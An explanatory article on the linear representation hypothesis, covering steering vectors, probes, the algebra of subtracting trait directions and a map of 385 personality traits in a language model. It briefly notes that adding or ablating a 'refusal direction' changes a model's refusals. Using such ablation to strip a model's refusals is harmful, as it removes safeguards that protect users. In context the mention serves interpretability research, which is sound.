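# Linear representations as directions in activation space: why flipping a learned direction can reverse a model's trait

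## What it means to say that a trait is a direction

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Between the input text and each prediction, the model computes long lists of numbers, which researchers can change while it runs. One of the simplest changes, called steering, is to add or subtract a fixed list. Depending on the list, adding it makes the model's replies more flattering, more honest, or crueller. Subtracting the same list usually weakens the trait and sometimes reverses it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes steering as a common technique and gives honesty and sycophancy (flattering the user) as examples of what it can shift.

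This result is puzzling because every list of numbers has a negative, but a character trait need not have one, and nobody designed the model to represent kindness as the negative of cruelty. The reversal might reflect how models store character, or it might come mostly from the arithmetic. The answer depends on what "the trait is a direction" means, and researchers have meant several things by it.

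### Activations and the arithmetic on them

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The list then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so the list is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the initial list as, in effect, a context-free definition of the token. Later layers add information from the preceding text. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

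An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. If the list has 4,096 numbers, it specifies a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, just as two numbers specify a point on a map. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. A direction is a line through the space with one end marked as positive, as north is on a map.

The dot product measures how far an activation lies along a direction. It multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. With lists of only three numbers, the activation (2, 5, 1) and the direction (2, 0, −1) give 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. A negative result would put the activation on the other side of zero. Because the dot product grows with the length of the vectors, researchers who care only about the angle divide by the lengths to get the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors,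 and −1 for vectors that point in exactly opposite directions.

### How to make a trait vector, and how a probe differs

The usual way to find a trait's direction uses two sets of responses, one that shows the trait and one that does not. Researchers run the model on both sets, record the activations at one layer, average them within each set, and subtract the second average from the first. If the activations average (3, 1, 2) for cruel replies and (1, 1, 3) for kind ones, the difference-of-means vector is (2, 0, −1). The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, like the middle entry here, but keeps any differences between them, including unintended ones. If the cruel replies also happened to be shorter, the vector would partly represent shortness.

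The choice of the second set matters a good deal if the vector will be subtracted. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, had another model continue 304 open-ended prefixes in two ways for each of 50 concepts, once to exemplify the concept and once neutrally. The resulting vectors run from the absence of a concept to its presence, and no examples of the opposite went into them. A cruelty vector computed from cruel and kind replies instead runs from kindness to cruelty, so it would be less surprising if subtracting it produced kindness.

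Steering with the vector is one line of algebra:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the vector and α is the steering coefficient, whose sign sets which way the activation moves. Subtracting v = (2, 0, −1) from h = (2, 5, 1) gives (0, 5, 2), and the dot product with v falls from 3 to −2. The drop of 5 is the dot product of v with itself. The same rule holds for any vector, meaningful or random, so the drop is no evidence about traits. The calculation also doesn't show how the later layers process the moved activation.

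A probe is a simple classifier that also yields a list of numbers as long as an activation. It takes the dot product of the activation with these numbers, called weights, adds a constant, and outputs yes if the total is above zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. Because the weights are trained to tell examples apart, they can point in a different direction from the one along which the model represents the concept, and the two directions can be confused.

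Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with two concepts, "cat" and "happy", that overlap inside the model. To use simple numbers, suppose the model adds (1, 0) to the activation when a text is about cats and (1, 1) when it is happy. A probe for "cat" must ignore happiness, and (1, −1) does so because its dot product is 1 with the cat vector and 0 with the happy one. This probe detects cats perfectly, but steering with it also reduces "happy", because adding (1, −1) is the same as adding twice the cat vector and subtracting the happy vector. The probe and the cat vector are 45 degrees apart, even though both can reasonably be called the "cat direction".

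In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the general point that a steering vector, which shifts activations, and a probe, which measures them, follow different rules under a change of coordinates. A single difference-of-means vector can still be used for both, but whether it does both well has to be tested. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses one this way for whether generated code is correct. Shafran and Geva measured how strongly a small step along each kind of vector disturbs a model's output. With steps of equal length, difference-of-means vectors scored 26.4% higher on this measure than probes and 90.4% higher than random directions. That is probably a good reason to build trait vectors from averages, although a disturbed output doesn't necessarily show more of the trait.

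### From king and queen to "features are directions"

The idea that a trait can be a direction predates chatbots. Around 2013, researchers training models that gave each word a single fixed vector noticed that some relations between words behaved like steps through the vector space. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) repeats a famous example in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". In this picture, gender is a direction, and reversing the step leads from "queen" back to "king".

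The evidence was weaker than the example suggested. The standard test excludes the words in the question from the possible answers. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed them, the nearest word was the starting word in 93% of cases, so king minus man plus woman lands roughly on king. For plurals, even a step in the wrong direction found the right answer 45% of the time, because a plural tends to sit close to its singular. Linzen also ran the analogies backwards, which should make no difference if the offset is a real direction. Accuracy fell by 11 points on average, and from 69% to 17% for pairs of US cities and states. Much of that drop was due to how crowded the space is around the target word, so it counts more against the test than against the directions. Still, the early success rates were poor evidence that the step is reversible.

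Word vectors did much worse on BATS, a broader analogy test that Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) introduced in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*. It has 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. GloVe, a widely used family of word vectors, had scored 75% on earlier analogy tests, according to Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, but it scored under 30% on BATS. Poor training doesn't explain the drop, because the GloVe vectors that Gladkova and colleagues trained scored 80.4% on the older Google test and 28.5% on BATS.

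Opposites scored somewhat higher than other relations of meaning, such as synonyms or parts and wholes, but still poorly. In a simpler model built from word counts, pairs like up and down reached 33% at best and gradable pairs like clean and dirty 19%. Kind and cruel are presumably more like clean and dirty. However, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) replaced the flawed test with better measures in *Analogies minus analogy test* and found that several popular sets of word vectors encode regular relations.

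The modern form of the claim comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, most of them at the AI company Anthropic. They proposed that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. If a text has several features at once, the activation is their sum:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where each W is a feature's direction and each x says how strongly the feature is present. Detecting the feature may take very complicated processing; only the last step, from features to activation, has to be linear. Their main argument for expecting this is about convenience. Most of a network's computation consists of linear functions, and if a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in a single step.

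That argument assumes that a dot product can recover any feature the model writes along a direction. Garg and colleagues prove that recovering features linearly takes more dimensions than recovering them with an unrestricted decoder. If k features are active at a time, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with k squared for a linear decoder, but only roughly with k if any decoder is allowed. Elhage and colleagues studied small artificial networks, and thought it very unclear what would carry over to real ones.

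### Strong, weak and causal versions

Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025, but researchers have been slower to agree on what it means.

In a 2024 essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished the strong claim that every feature a network uses is a direction from the weak claim that some are. Smith thinks that the evidence supports the weak claim well and that the strong one is much more speculative. The strong claim also has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which models arrange in a circle. Lee and colleagues point out that the weak claim can't be refuted, because whenever a feature turns out not to be a direction, a defender can reply that the claim never covered that feature.

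A causal version comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They start from pairs that differ in one concept only, such as "king" and "queen", and the version makes three claims about them:

- the differences within all such pairs lie along a shared direction;
- a linear probe can measure the concept;
- adding a vector can change the concept.

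Park and colleagues proved that the directions for measuring a concept and for steering it correspond under a particular inner product, which is a rule for computing dot products and hence angles. This is the version closest to what people want from a trait vector, since it connects measuring a trait to changing it. However, the proofs cover only the model's final layer, while experiments mostly find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has a good explanation for the mismatch. For example, one of the studies in the survey by Lee and colleagues found that probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28 for a group of features that included sycophancy, refusal and pessimism.

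Cosine similarity also depends on the choice of inner product. Stretching the coordinates changes most angles, so a cosine of −0.4 between two trait vectors partly reflects the coordinates chosen. Exact opposites are an exception, because v and −v stay opposite under any such stretching. A cosine near zero is also weak evidence about how two traits are related, because even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions.

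Lee and colleagues propose testing claims about a specific model, layer, feature and dataset, which can be shown to be false, instead of asking whether the hypothesis is true in general. The definition of the feature alone can decide the result. Their best example is a small network that other researchers had trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers probed the same network for whether the piece was *mine* or *yours*, from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

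This standard is demanding for traits. It requires a specific claim, such as "At layer 15 of this model, on these 500 prompts, a linear readout predicts a grader's cruelty scores to within this error," rather than "Models have a cruelty direction." The layer 15 result may or may not carry over to layer 20, to another model, or to a different idea of cruelty.

### Reading a concept and using it

Even a claim that specific is only about reading a concept from the activations. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, which is whether a linear readout can recover the concept at a given point in the model, from its use, which is whether the rest of the model draws on it when producing the output. A representation can be formed without being used, just as a thermometer on an engine may track its speed very well even though heating the thermometer will not make the engine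 go faster.

Probes can mislead even about what information can be read from a model's activations, because a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers therefore run control tasks with random labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains. To test whether the model uses the information, they have to intervene in the model, for instance by removing the direction the probe found and checking whether the model performs worse.

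A direction that a probe can use to detect a trait often does not drive the model's behaviour. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites work on tool-using agents in which a probe scored 99% at separating the cases, on a scale where guessing gets 50%, yet the model failed to act on the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a probe for true and false statements with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary features most closely aligned with the probe were often not the ones that drove the model's answers. Selecting features by how they fire as well as by their alignment changed behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as selecting by alignment alone.

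Steering is a better test of whether a model uses a direction. In the best-known example, recounted by Beckmann and Queloz, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and forced it to ten times its normal maximum, and the model declared that it *was* the bridge. A feature the model didn't use could not have had that effect. But successful steering does not prove that the vector means what its label says. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla checked steering vectors for 950 concepts against the dictionary features that ought to match them, and the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. The dictionaries, whose reliability is disputed, may explain some of this mismatch, but it would be rash to blame them for all of it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends combining readout with steering, as a stricter test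 than either alone.

The type of intervention also matters. Yao and colleagues discuss well-known work on a "refusal direction", in which researchers added a vector to activations and, separately, ablated the same vector by removing the part of each activation that lay along it. Both interventions worked. But ablating v is the same as ablating −v, because both lie on the same line. A successful ablation can therefore show that a model uses a direction for refusal without showing what lies on the negative side.

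Four kinds of evidence bear on that negative side. Theory can show when a change of sign must reverse an output, under assumptions that a real model may not meet. Geometric measurements can show whether the vectors for kindness and cruelty point in opposite directions, but not whether later layers process them as opposites. Interventions can show that moving an activation in either direction changes behaviour, and over what range of coefficients. Training experiments can show whether fine-tuning, which changes the model itself rather than a single run, also moves it along a trait direction, and whether pushing the other way during training prevents the change.

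## Why a minus sign can reverse an output: the mathematics

The theory is clearest at the model's final step, which converts the last activation into probabilities, because the reversal there follows from simple algebra. Reversal is less certain when the activation is shifted in an earlier layer, since it still has to pass through later layers that rescale it and transform it nonlinearly.

### The last layer

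Call the final activation h. For every token y in its vocabulary, the model also stores a fixed list of numbers g(y), as long as h, known as the token's unembedding vector. The token's score is h · g(y), and its probability is

P(y) = exp(h · g(y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the exponentials over all tokens, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Now compare two possible next words, "gentle" and "harsh". Dividing one probability by the other cancels Z, and taking the logarithm removes the exponentials:

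log [P(gentle) / P(harsh)] = h · d, where d = g(gentle) − g(harsh)

The left-hand side is the log-odds. It is zero when the two words are equally likely and positive when "gentle" is more likely. Steering replaces h with h + αv, which gives

(h + αv) · d = h · d + α(v · d)

The number v · d is the same for every prompt, so adding v and subtracting it shift the log-odds by equal and opposite amounts. The two words draw level at

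α = −(h · d) / (v · d)

and beyond that coefficient the other word is ahead. Suppose the log-odds start at 2, which makes "gentle" about 7.4 times as likely as "harsh", and v · d is 4. The words draw level at α = −0.5. At α = −1 the log-odds are −2, and "harsh" is 7.4 times as likely as "gentle". None of this depends on what v means. Any vector that isn't perpendicular to d will do, including a random one, although a random one will usually need a much larger coefficient.

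Adding and subtracting v shift the log-odds by the same amount in opposite directions, but the changes in probability can differ greatly. If the next word has to be one of the two, "gentle" starts at 88%. Adding v raises it to 99.8%, and subtracting v lowers it to 12%. Someone who only counted outputs might conclude that v is better at making the model harsh than gentle. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives the same linear relationship for whole concepts instead of words, assuming that an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular concept vectors.

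Park and colleagues extended the result from one pair of words to every pair that differs in the same concept. If the differences between "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman", and other such pairs all lie along one direction, then v · d has the same sign for all of them, and one minus sign reverses them all. The size of v · d still varies, so the pairs flip at different coefficients. In a demonstration with LLaMA-2, an older open model from Meta, they added growing multiples of a male-to-female vector to the model's representation of "Long live the". The most likely next word was "king" at a coefficient of 0, "Queen" at 0.1, and "queen" from 0.2 to 0.4. They used only positive coefficients, but the choice of sign is a convention, and if they had defined the vector as female-to-male, the same experiment would have been a subtraction.

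A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so a third word can become more probable than both words in a pair. As α grows, a word's probability rises while its dot product with v is above the vocabulary's average, weighted by the current probabilities. But that average also rises, and it eventually exceeds the dot product of nearly every word. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved for a simplified model that the probabilities of most words therefore rise to a single peak and then fall. The exceptions are the words with the highest dot product, whose probabilities keep rising, and those with the lowest, whose probabilities keep falling. As α becomes more negative, the probabilities of the lowest group keep rising and those of the highest group keep falling.

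Under strong subtraction, the words that rank highest are those with the most negative dot products with v, and the algebra doesn't require them to be antonyms of the trait. In the simplified model, where every word belongs to exactly one concept, the definitions imply that these words come from the negative set researchers used to build v. If that set was all cruelty, subtraction brings out cruel words. If it was a random mixture, the highest-ranking words come from somewhere in that mixture and need not be cruel.

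### Earlier layers

Researchers usually steer well before the last layer. Let F(h) be the final log-odds of "gentle" over "harsh", now as a function of an activation h at, say, layer 15. If the later layers respond smoothly, a power series describes what a small step does:

F(h + αv) = F(h) + αb + α²c + …

Here b is the slope of F along v, and c is half the curvature of F in that direction. Replacing α with −α changes the sign of αb but not of α²c. With b = 4 and c = −1, a coefficient of 0.1 raises the log-odds by 0.39 and −0.1 lowers them by 0.41, which is nearly symmetric. At 1 and −1 the changes are +3 and −5. At 5 and −5 they are −5 and −45, so even adding v makes the reply harsher. A two-term series is unreliable at coefficients this large, but it illustrates how adding a vector can raise the log-odds at small coefficients and lower them at large ones.

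Results for both signs are enough to separate the two effects. Half the difference between the changes at α and −α contains only the terms that reverse, and half their sum contains only the terms that don't. In the example, these are 4 and −1 at α = 1.

The slope is probably a bigger problem than the curvature. At the last layer, the slope is v · d for every prompt, but at layer 15 it depends on h, so the same vector can have a steep slope on one prompt, a flat one on another, and a negative one on a third. When the slope is negative, adding "kindness" makes the reply harsher. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that some vectors reliably detect a concept but steer against it.

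Part of the last-layer formula still holds when the vector is added at an earlier layer. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so αv reaches the end of the model, along with any changes it causes in later layers' outputs. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tests this direct route in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, by multiplying steering vectors directly by the unembedding vectors. Across 27 concepts, the result for the target word correlated at 0.73 with how much steering raised that word's probability. For odd and even numbers, the word "odd" ranked 13,440th in the vocabulary by this measure, and steering had almost no effect.

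Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured the second-order term. They computed how sharply the negative log-probability of a target word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, curves as the steering vector changes. The second-order term grows with the square of the coefficient and has two sources. One is the bending of the later layers, which can be positive or negative. The other comes from the softmax formula and is never negative, so it makes the target word less likely than the slope alone would predict, whichever sign the coefficient has. Azizi and colleagues argue that this second source is usually larger.

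Azizi and colleagues also found that the curvature varies greatly between directions. Across 36 combinations of model, task and layer, the curvature along the sharpest direction was 50 to 3,727 times that along the flattest one they measured. Only 1–5% of a typical difference-of-means vector, by squared length, lay along the 15 sharpest directions. Removing that part hardly turned the vector (its cosine similarity with the original stayed above 0.974), but it cut the curvature along the vector by a median factor of four. Much of the term that keeps its sign when the vector is flipped therefore seems to come from a small part of the vector. They attribute this part to the sensitivity of the later layers, not to the concept.

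### Why the damage doesn't change sign

General performance is a special case because its slope should be about zero. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that comes next. Training minimises cross-entropy, and at a minimum, a small step in any direction, forwards or backwards, has no first-order effect. The change therefore starts with the α² term, which can only increase cross-entropy.

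Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved this for their simplified model, assuming it has learned its data perfectly. They then steered eleven real language models and measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. In every model, the loss was lowest near zero steering and rose in both directions. Subtracting a trait vector can thus reverse the trait but still harm fluency.

Other results mostly fit this account. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, fell by only a couple of percentage points at coefficients of both +1 and −1. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models a system's usefulness with a curve that only falls as steering moves the activation away from its normal region. It explains this shape by arguing that steering vectors are nearly perpendicular to the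 direction for usefulness, which again leaves no first-order term. The fitted curves typically had an R² above 0.97.

However, the slope is zero only on average over text like the training text, and on a particular exam it can be positive or negative. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that some vectors slightly improved a small Gemma model's MMLU score at weak positive coefficients, and that the gains disappeared or became losses when the researchers reversed the vectors. A first-order term would behave this way. Some side effects therefore probably come from the concept itself, rather than from generic damage, and reverse along with it.

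At very large coefficients, αv is much bigger than the rest of the activation. The model rescales its activation to a standard size just before the output, so almost nothing but the direction of αv is left. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the scores then approach fixed values that depend on v and the sign of α but not on the prompt. In Llama models, rescaling −v gives exactly the negative of rescaling v, so changing the sign of α reverses the ranking of the whole vocabulary in this limit. The reversal is therefore nearly exact for tiny coefficients, which have almost no effect, and for enormous ones, which make the output almost independent of the prompt. Useful steering requires coefficients between these extremes, where neither guarantee applies.

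### Subtraction, reflection and ablation

"Flipping" a trait can mean several different operations, and they don't give the same result. Suppose that activations have three numbers, and that they average (5, 3, 1) for kind replies and (5, −1, 2) for cruel ones. Subtracting the cruel average from the kind one gives v = (0, 4, −1), so the positive end of v is kindness. The midpoint between the averages is (5, 1, 1.5). A natural score for kindness is the distance from the midpoint, dotted with v:

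score = (h − midpoint) · v

The kind average scores 8.5, the cruel average scores −8.5, and the boundary between them is at 0. A new activation, (6, 2.5, 1), differs from the midpoint by (1, 1.5, −0.5). It scores 0 + 6 + 0.5 = 6.5, which marks it as a little less kind than the average kind reply.

| Operation | New activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 2.5, 1) | 6.5 |
| Subtract v | (6, −1.5, 2) | −10.5 |
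| Reflect across the boundary | (6, −0.56, 1.76) | −6.5 |
| Ablate, measuring from the midpoint | (6, 0.97, 1.38) | 0 |
| Ablate, measuring from the origin | (6, 0.38, 1.53) | −2.5 |
| Negate the whole activation | (−6, −2.5, −1) | −11.5 |

Subtracting v lowers every score by 17, the dot product of v with itself. Here the score falls to −10.5, which is below the average for cruel replies. An activation that started at 20 would fall only to 3 and would still count as kind.

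Reflection moves each activation by twice its distance from the boundary, here by subtracting about 0.76v, and always reverses the sign of the score. If a reply is already cruel, with a score of −6.5, subtracting a fixed multiple of v makes it crueller, while reflection makes it kind. Inverting a model's character and making it cruel therefore need different operations, and steering with a fixed negative coefficient only does the second.

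Ablation measured from the midpoint moves the activation half as far as reflection does and puts it on the boundary. Researchers usually measure from the origin, (0, 0, 0), instead, which removes all of h that lies along v. The midpoint has a dot product of 2.5 with v, so an activation with nothing left along v scores −2.5. On this scale, removing the component along v makes the reply mildly cruel, but only because the origin is on the cruel side of the boundary.

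The last row negates the whole activation, which is the most literal way to put a minus sign in front of a personality. This also changes the first coordinate from 6 to −6. Kind and cruel replies have the same average on that coordinate, so it presumably encodes something unrelated to the trait, such as the text being in English. Negating only the trait vector leaves such features unchanged.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) treats having an attribute as being above a threshold along a direction, and proves that moving the origin can make the threshold zero. In the example, "h · v is above 2.5" and "the score is above 0" are the same test. With several attributes, a single move must make all the thresholds zero, which is always possible if no direction is a linear combination of the others.

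Opposites break that condition, because −v is a multiple of v. Suppose a reply counts as kind if it scores above 3 and cruel if it scores below −3. No choice of origin puts both thresholds at zero, because a neutral band lies between them. Ablation with the midpoint as the origin would put the activation in that band, so the model would stop being kind without becoming cruel.

### Steering vectors and probes are different objects

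In the worked example, the subtraction uses v as a displacement (a step from one activation to another), and the score uses it as a probe. Yao and colleagues treat displacements and probes as different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

A displacement and a probe transform differently when the coordinates change. Suppose activations have two numbers, and we double the first one everywhere and adjust the later layers to keep the model's outputs the same. A displacement of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but a probe of (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to keep its readings the same. The two vectors were identical before the change and are now 37 degrees apart. In general, if an activation h becomes Ah for some invertible matrix A, a displacement v becomes Av and a probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A.

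The dot product of the displacement with the probe is 2 both before and after the change of coordinates. Whether subtracting v lowers a given reading therefore doesn't depend on the coordinates, although whether a steering vector and a probe "point the same way" does. The last-layer derivation doesn't depend on the coordinates either, because v is a displacement and d, the difference between two words' unembedding vectors, acts as a probe.

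Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for converting probes into displacements, except sending them all to zero, is consistent under every invertible change of coordinates. An inner product gives a rule that is consistent only under changes that preserve lengths and angles. If researchers use just the displacement's direction and ignore its length, the rule is also consistent under uniform rescaling.

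Among the operations in the table, reflection and ablation need an inner product, while subtraction does not. Reflection and ablation use v first as a probe, to determine how far to move, and then as a displacement, to make the move. The length of v affects subtraction but cancels out in reflection and ablation. Yao and colleagues accept both adding and ablating the refusal vector as valid, but they argue that neither is enough to establish that there is a single refusal direction.

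A coefficient of −1 doesn't move activations by the same amount in every paper, because papers scale their steering vectors differently. One common recipe rescales the vectors to a standard length across behaviours but not across layers, and another doesn't rescale them at all.

A trained model has particular coordinates, so the angles between its vectors are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues agree, but they say that anyone who wants to claim more should show that the geometry is stable across training runs. That seems fair to ask of anyone who draws conclusions about how language models represent character from the angle between two trait vectors in a single model.

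### The causal inner product

To build the inner product that links steering with measurement, Park and colleagues started from concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Their inner product has to make such concepts perpendicular. Under some further assumptions, this leads to a formula:

steering vector = C⁻¹ × (average difference between paired words)

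where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, a table of how their entries vary together across the vocabulary. Adding this vector should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting "King" relative to "king". In theory, this holds for any coefficient, positive or negative. Their experiments with LLaMA-2 agreed with the prediction for positive ones. Of the 27 concepts they examined, only one, the relation between a thing and its part, didn't seem to have a consistent direction.

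The theory behind the formula leaves one free number for each dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principle for doing so. Later work cited by Lee and colleagues also weakens their evidence that unrelated concepts come out perpendicular, because this kind of rescaling made even random vectors nearly perpendicular.

### Why training might produce directions

The algebra so far takes v as given and doesn't explain why words that differ in one concept should differ along a consistent direction. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons, both of which come from training on next-token prediction. The paper treats language as a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts. The preceding text settles some of them, and the next token settles the rest. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles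 royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word could be "king" or "queen".

Suppose that the model gives female over male the same log-odds in every context that leaves gender open, whatever else the context settles. These log-odds are the dot product of the context's vector with the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king", and also with the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man". Since the two differences have the same dot product with every such context vector, they must be parallel, apart from any component orthogonal to all those context vectors.

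This condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but character traits are unlikely to be. Kind people in stories and conversations also tend to be polite and patient, so the odds of a kind word depend heavily on which other traits the text has already shown.

The second reason applies even when the log-odds don't match. When a context establishes that a ruler is female, the probability of "king" should be zero. The softmax formula never gives exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the log-odds towards infinity, and the difference vector keeps growing. Earlier work showed that, for this kind of loss, gradient descent, the standard training method, gradually turns the vector towards the direction that separates the two groups of contexts by the widest margin. The separation problem is the same for every male–female pair, so every pair ends up with the same direction.

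Jiang and colleagues proved this for a simplified part of the training problem, with the context vectors fixed. They then let the context vectors train too, under an assumption about their starting values, and proved that the difference between "female" and "male" contexts lines up with the difference between the word vectors. This alignment matters for steering because a difference-of-means vector is computed from contexts, but the word vectors determine the output.

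In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarities were all above 0.97. In LLaMA-2, word differences and context differences aligned better for the same concept than for different ones, but the similarities were much lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues used the absolute value of the cosine for this comparison, so the test couldn't distinguish a direction from its opposite.

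For traits, the theory's biggest limitation is its assumption that concepts are yes-or-no. The theory doesn't determine whether kind and cruel are the two values of one concept or whether a model has two concepts, kind or not and cruel or not. If they are one concept, the theory predicts a single line with kindness at one end and cruelty at the other. If they are two, it predicts a separate direction for each, and subtracting kindness leads only to its absence. The theory explains why a contrast that the model already treats as a single variable would become a line, but it doesn't show that opposite traits share a line.

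Single words are also a poor fit for traits. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that "The earth is flat" is untrue although no single token makes it so. Likewise, a paragraph can be cruel even if each word in it is harmless. Even the standard example, "king" and "queen", is ambiguous, because the words also differ in their first letter and are neighbouring playing cards.

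This theory, like the proofs of Park and colleagues, covers only the final layer, although steering tends to work best in the middle ones. Both groups define the model as a softmax over dot products between a context vector and the unembedding vectors, which is only true just before the output. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, researchers also most often found nonlinear representations in the last layer. One proposed explanation covers why middle layers carry better information in general, but not why that information should be represented linearly. The middle layers aren't always best, either. In the tests on Gemma-2-2B in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, steering at the middle layer had almost no useful effect, or a negative one.

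## How traits and their opposites are arranged inside models

The theory of the final layer doesn't settle whether kind and cruel are two ends of one variable or two separate concepts. Researchers can look for an answer without changing the model by extracting vectors for many traits and measuring the angles between them. These measurements have revealed a good deal of structure, much of it familiar from human psychology, but surprisingly little about opposites, mostly because of how researchers make the vectors.

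### A map of 385 traits

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of models with people. Its human data come from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters on scales with a trait at each end, such as cowardly to brave. The quiz had collected 77.4 million ratings from 3.4 million raters. Geng and colleagues took the average ratings of 2,000 characters on each scale, then correlated every scale with every other to produce a table of which traits go together in people's impressions. If characters rated as brave also tend to be rated as loyal, for example, those two scales correlate positively.

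Geng and colleagues then made a matching table for Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For each scale, another model wrote ten scenarios in which people at the two ends would act differently. Qwen responded to each scenario in the role of a character known for the trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning". Each pole had five characters, who gave three replies per scenario, for a total of 150 replies. A third model scored the replies, and 385 scales had enough clear examples at both ends. For each of these scales, they computed a difference-of-means vector at layer 20, then correlated the vectors with one another.

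The Mantel correlation measures how well two such tables agree. It is the ordinary correlation between the human numbers and the model's numbers across all pairs of scales. Here it was 0.77 across 73,920 pairs. When Geng and colleagues shuffled the model's scales at random, the correlation stayed near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Leaving out pairs of scales that people treat as nearly interchangeable lowered it only to 0.71, so the agreement doesn't come only from synonyms, which any decent model of language would place together.

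The character names are a bigger worry. Geng and colleagues chose the characters for each pole from the human ratings, so two scales that people rate alike often share characters. If the same villain supplies the replies for "cruel" and for "cold", the two vectors will tend to line up regardless of how the model handles the words. On the 220 scales where every type of prompt worked, the correlation was 0.775 with characters and trait words, 0.707 with characters alone, and 0.635 with trait words alone. The last figure is still high, and it is the safest because those prompts don't use characters.

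However, prompts without character names didn't produce enough clear examples of the morally bad end for 18 of the 54 scales that had one, because Qwen often didn't portray that end unless it was playing a named character. The 220 scales therefore leave out some of the contrasts most relevant to a question about kindness and cruelty.

Agreement also varied between scales. Geng and colleagues correlated each scale's row in the model's table with its row in the human table, and the median correlation was 0.80. The highest was 0.92, for empath–psychopath. Coke–Pepsi was only 0.10, and androgynous–gendered was slightly negative. Most of the scales with low correlations were ones that people don't agree on much or that don't apply to most characters.

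### Warmth and competence

Geng and colleagues also used principal component analysis to find the axes along which the model's 385 vectors vary most. The first axis accounted for 37% of the variance and separated knowledgeable from ignorant, precise from vague, and diligent from lazy. The second accounted for 22% and separated warm from cold, forgiving from vengeful, and kind from cruel. Psychologists call these axes competence and warmth. In 1968, Rosenberg and colleagues found a very similar pair in people's judgements of which trait words belong together.

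A kindness vector probably contains a lot of general warmth, so subtracting it to steer a model should also make the model less friendly and less cheerful. But kindness isn't just a position on the warmth axis. The two axes leave 41% of the variance unexplained, and it takes 21 axes to explain 90%.

The vectors work to some extent on text that wasn't used to make them. Geng and colleagues ran Qwen on quoted dialogue from 256 other characters and compared its activations with all 385 vectors. For the median character, the readings correlated at 0.33 with human ratings, and the correlation was positive for 95% of characters. The vectors seem to pick up how a character speaks, and the clearest failures were characters whose speech doesn't match their personality. For example, Aladdin's clever lines came out as studious and disciplined, whereas people rate him as a spontaneous goof-off.

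### Desirable and undesirable traits

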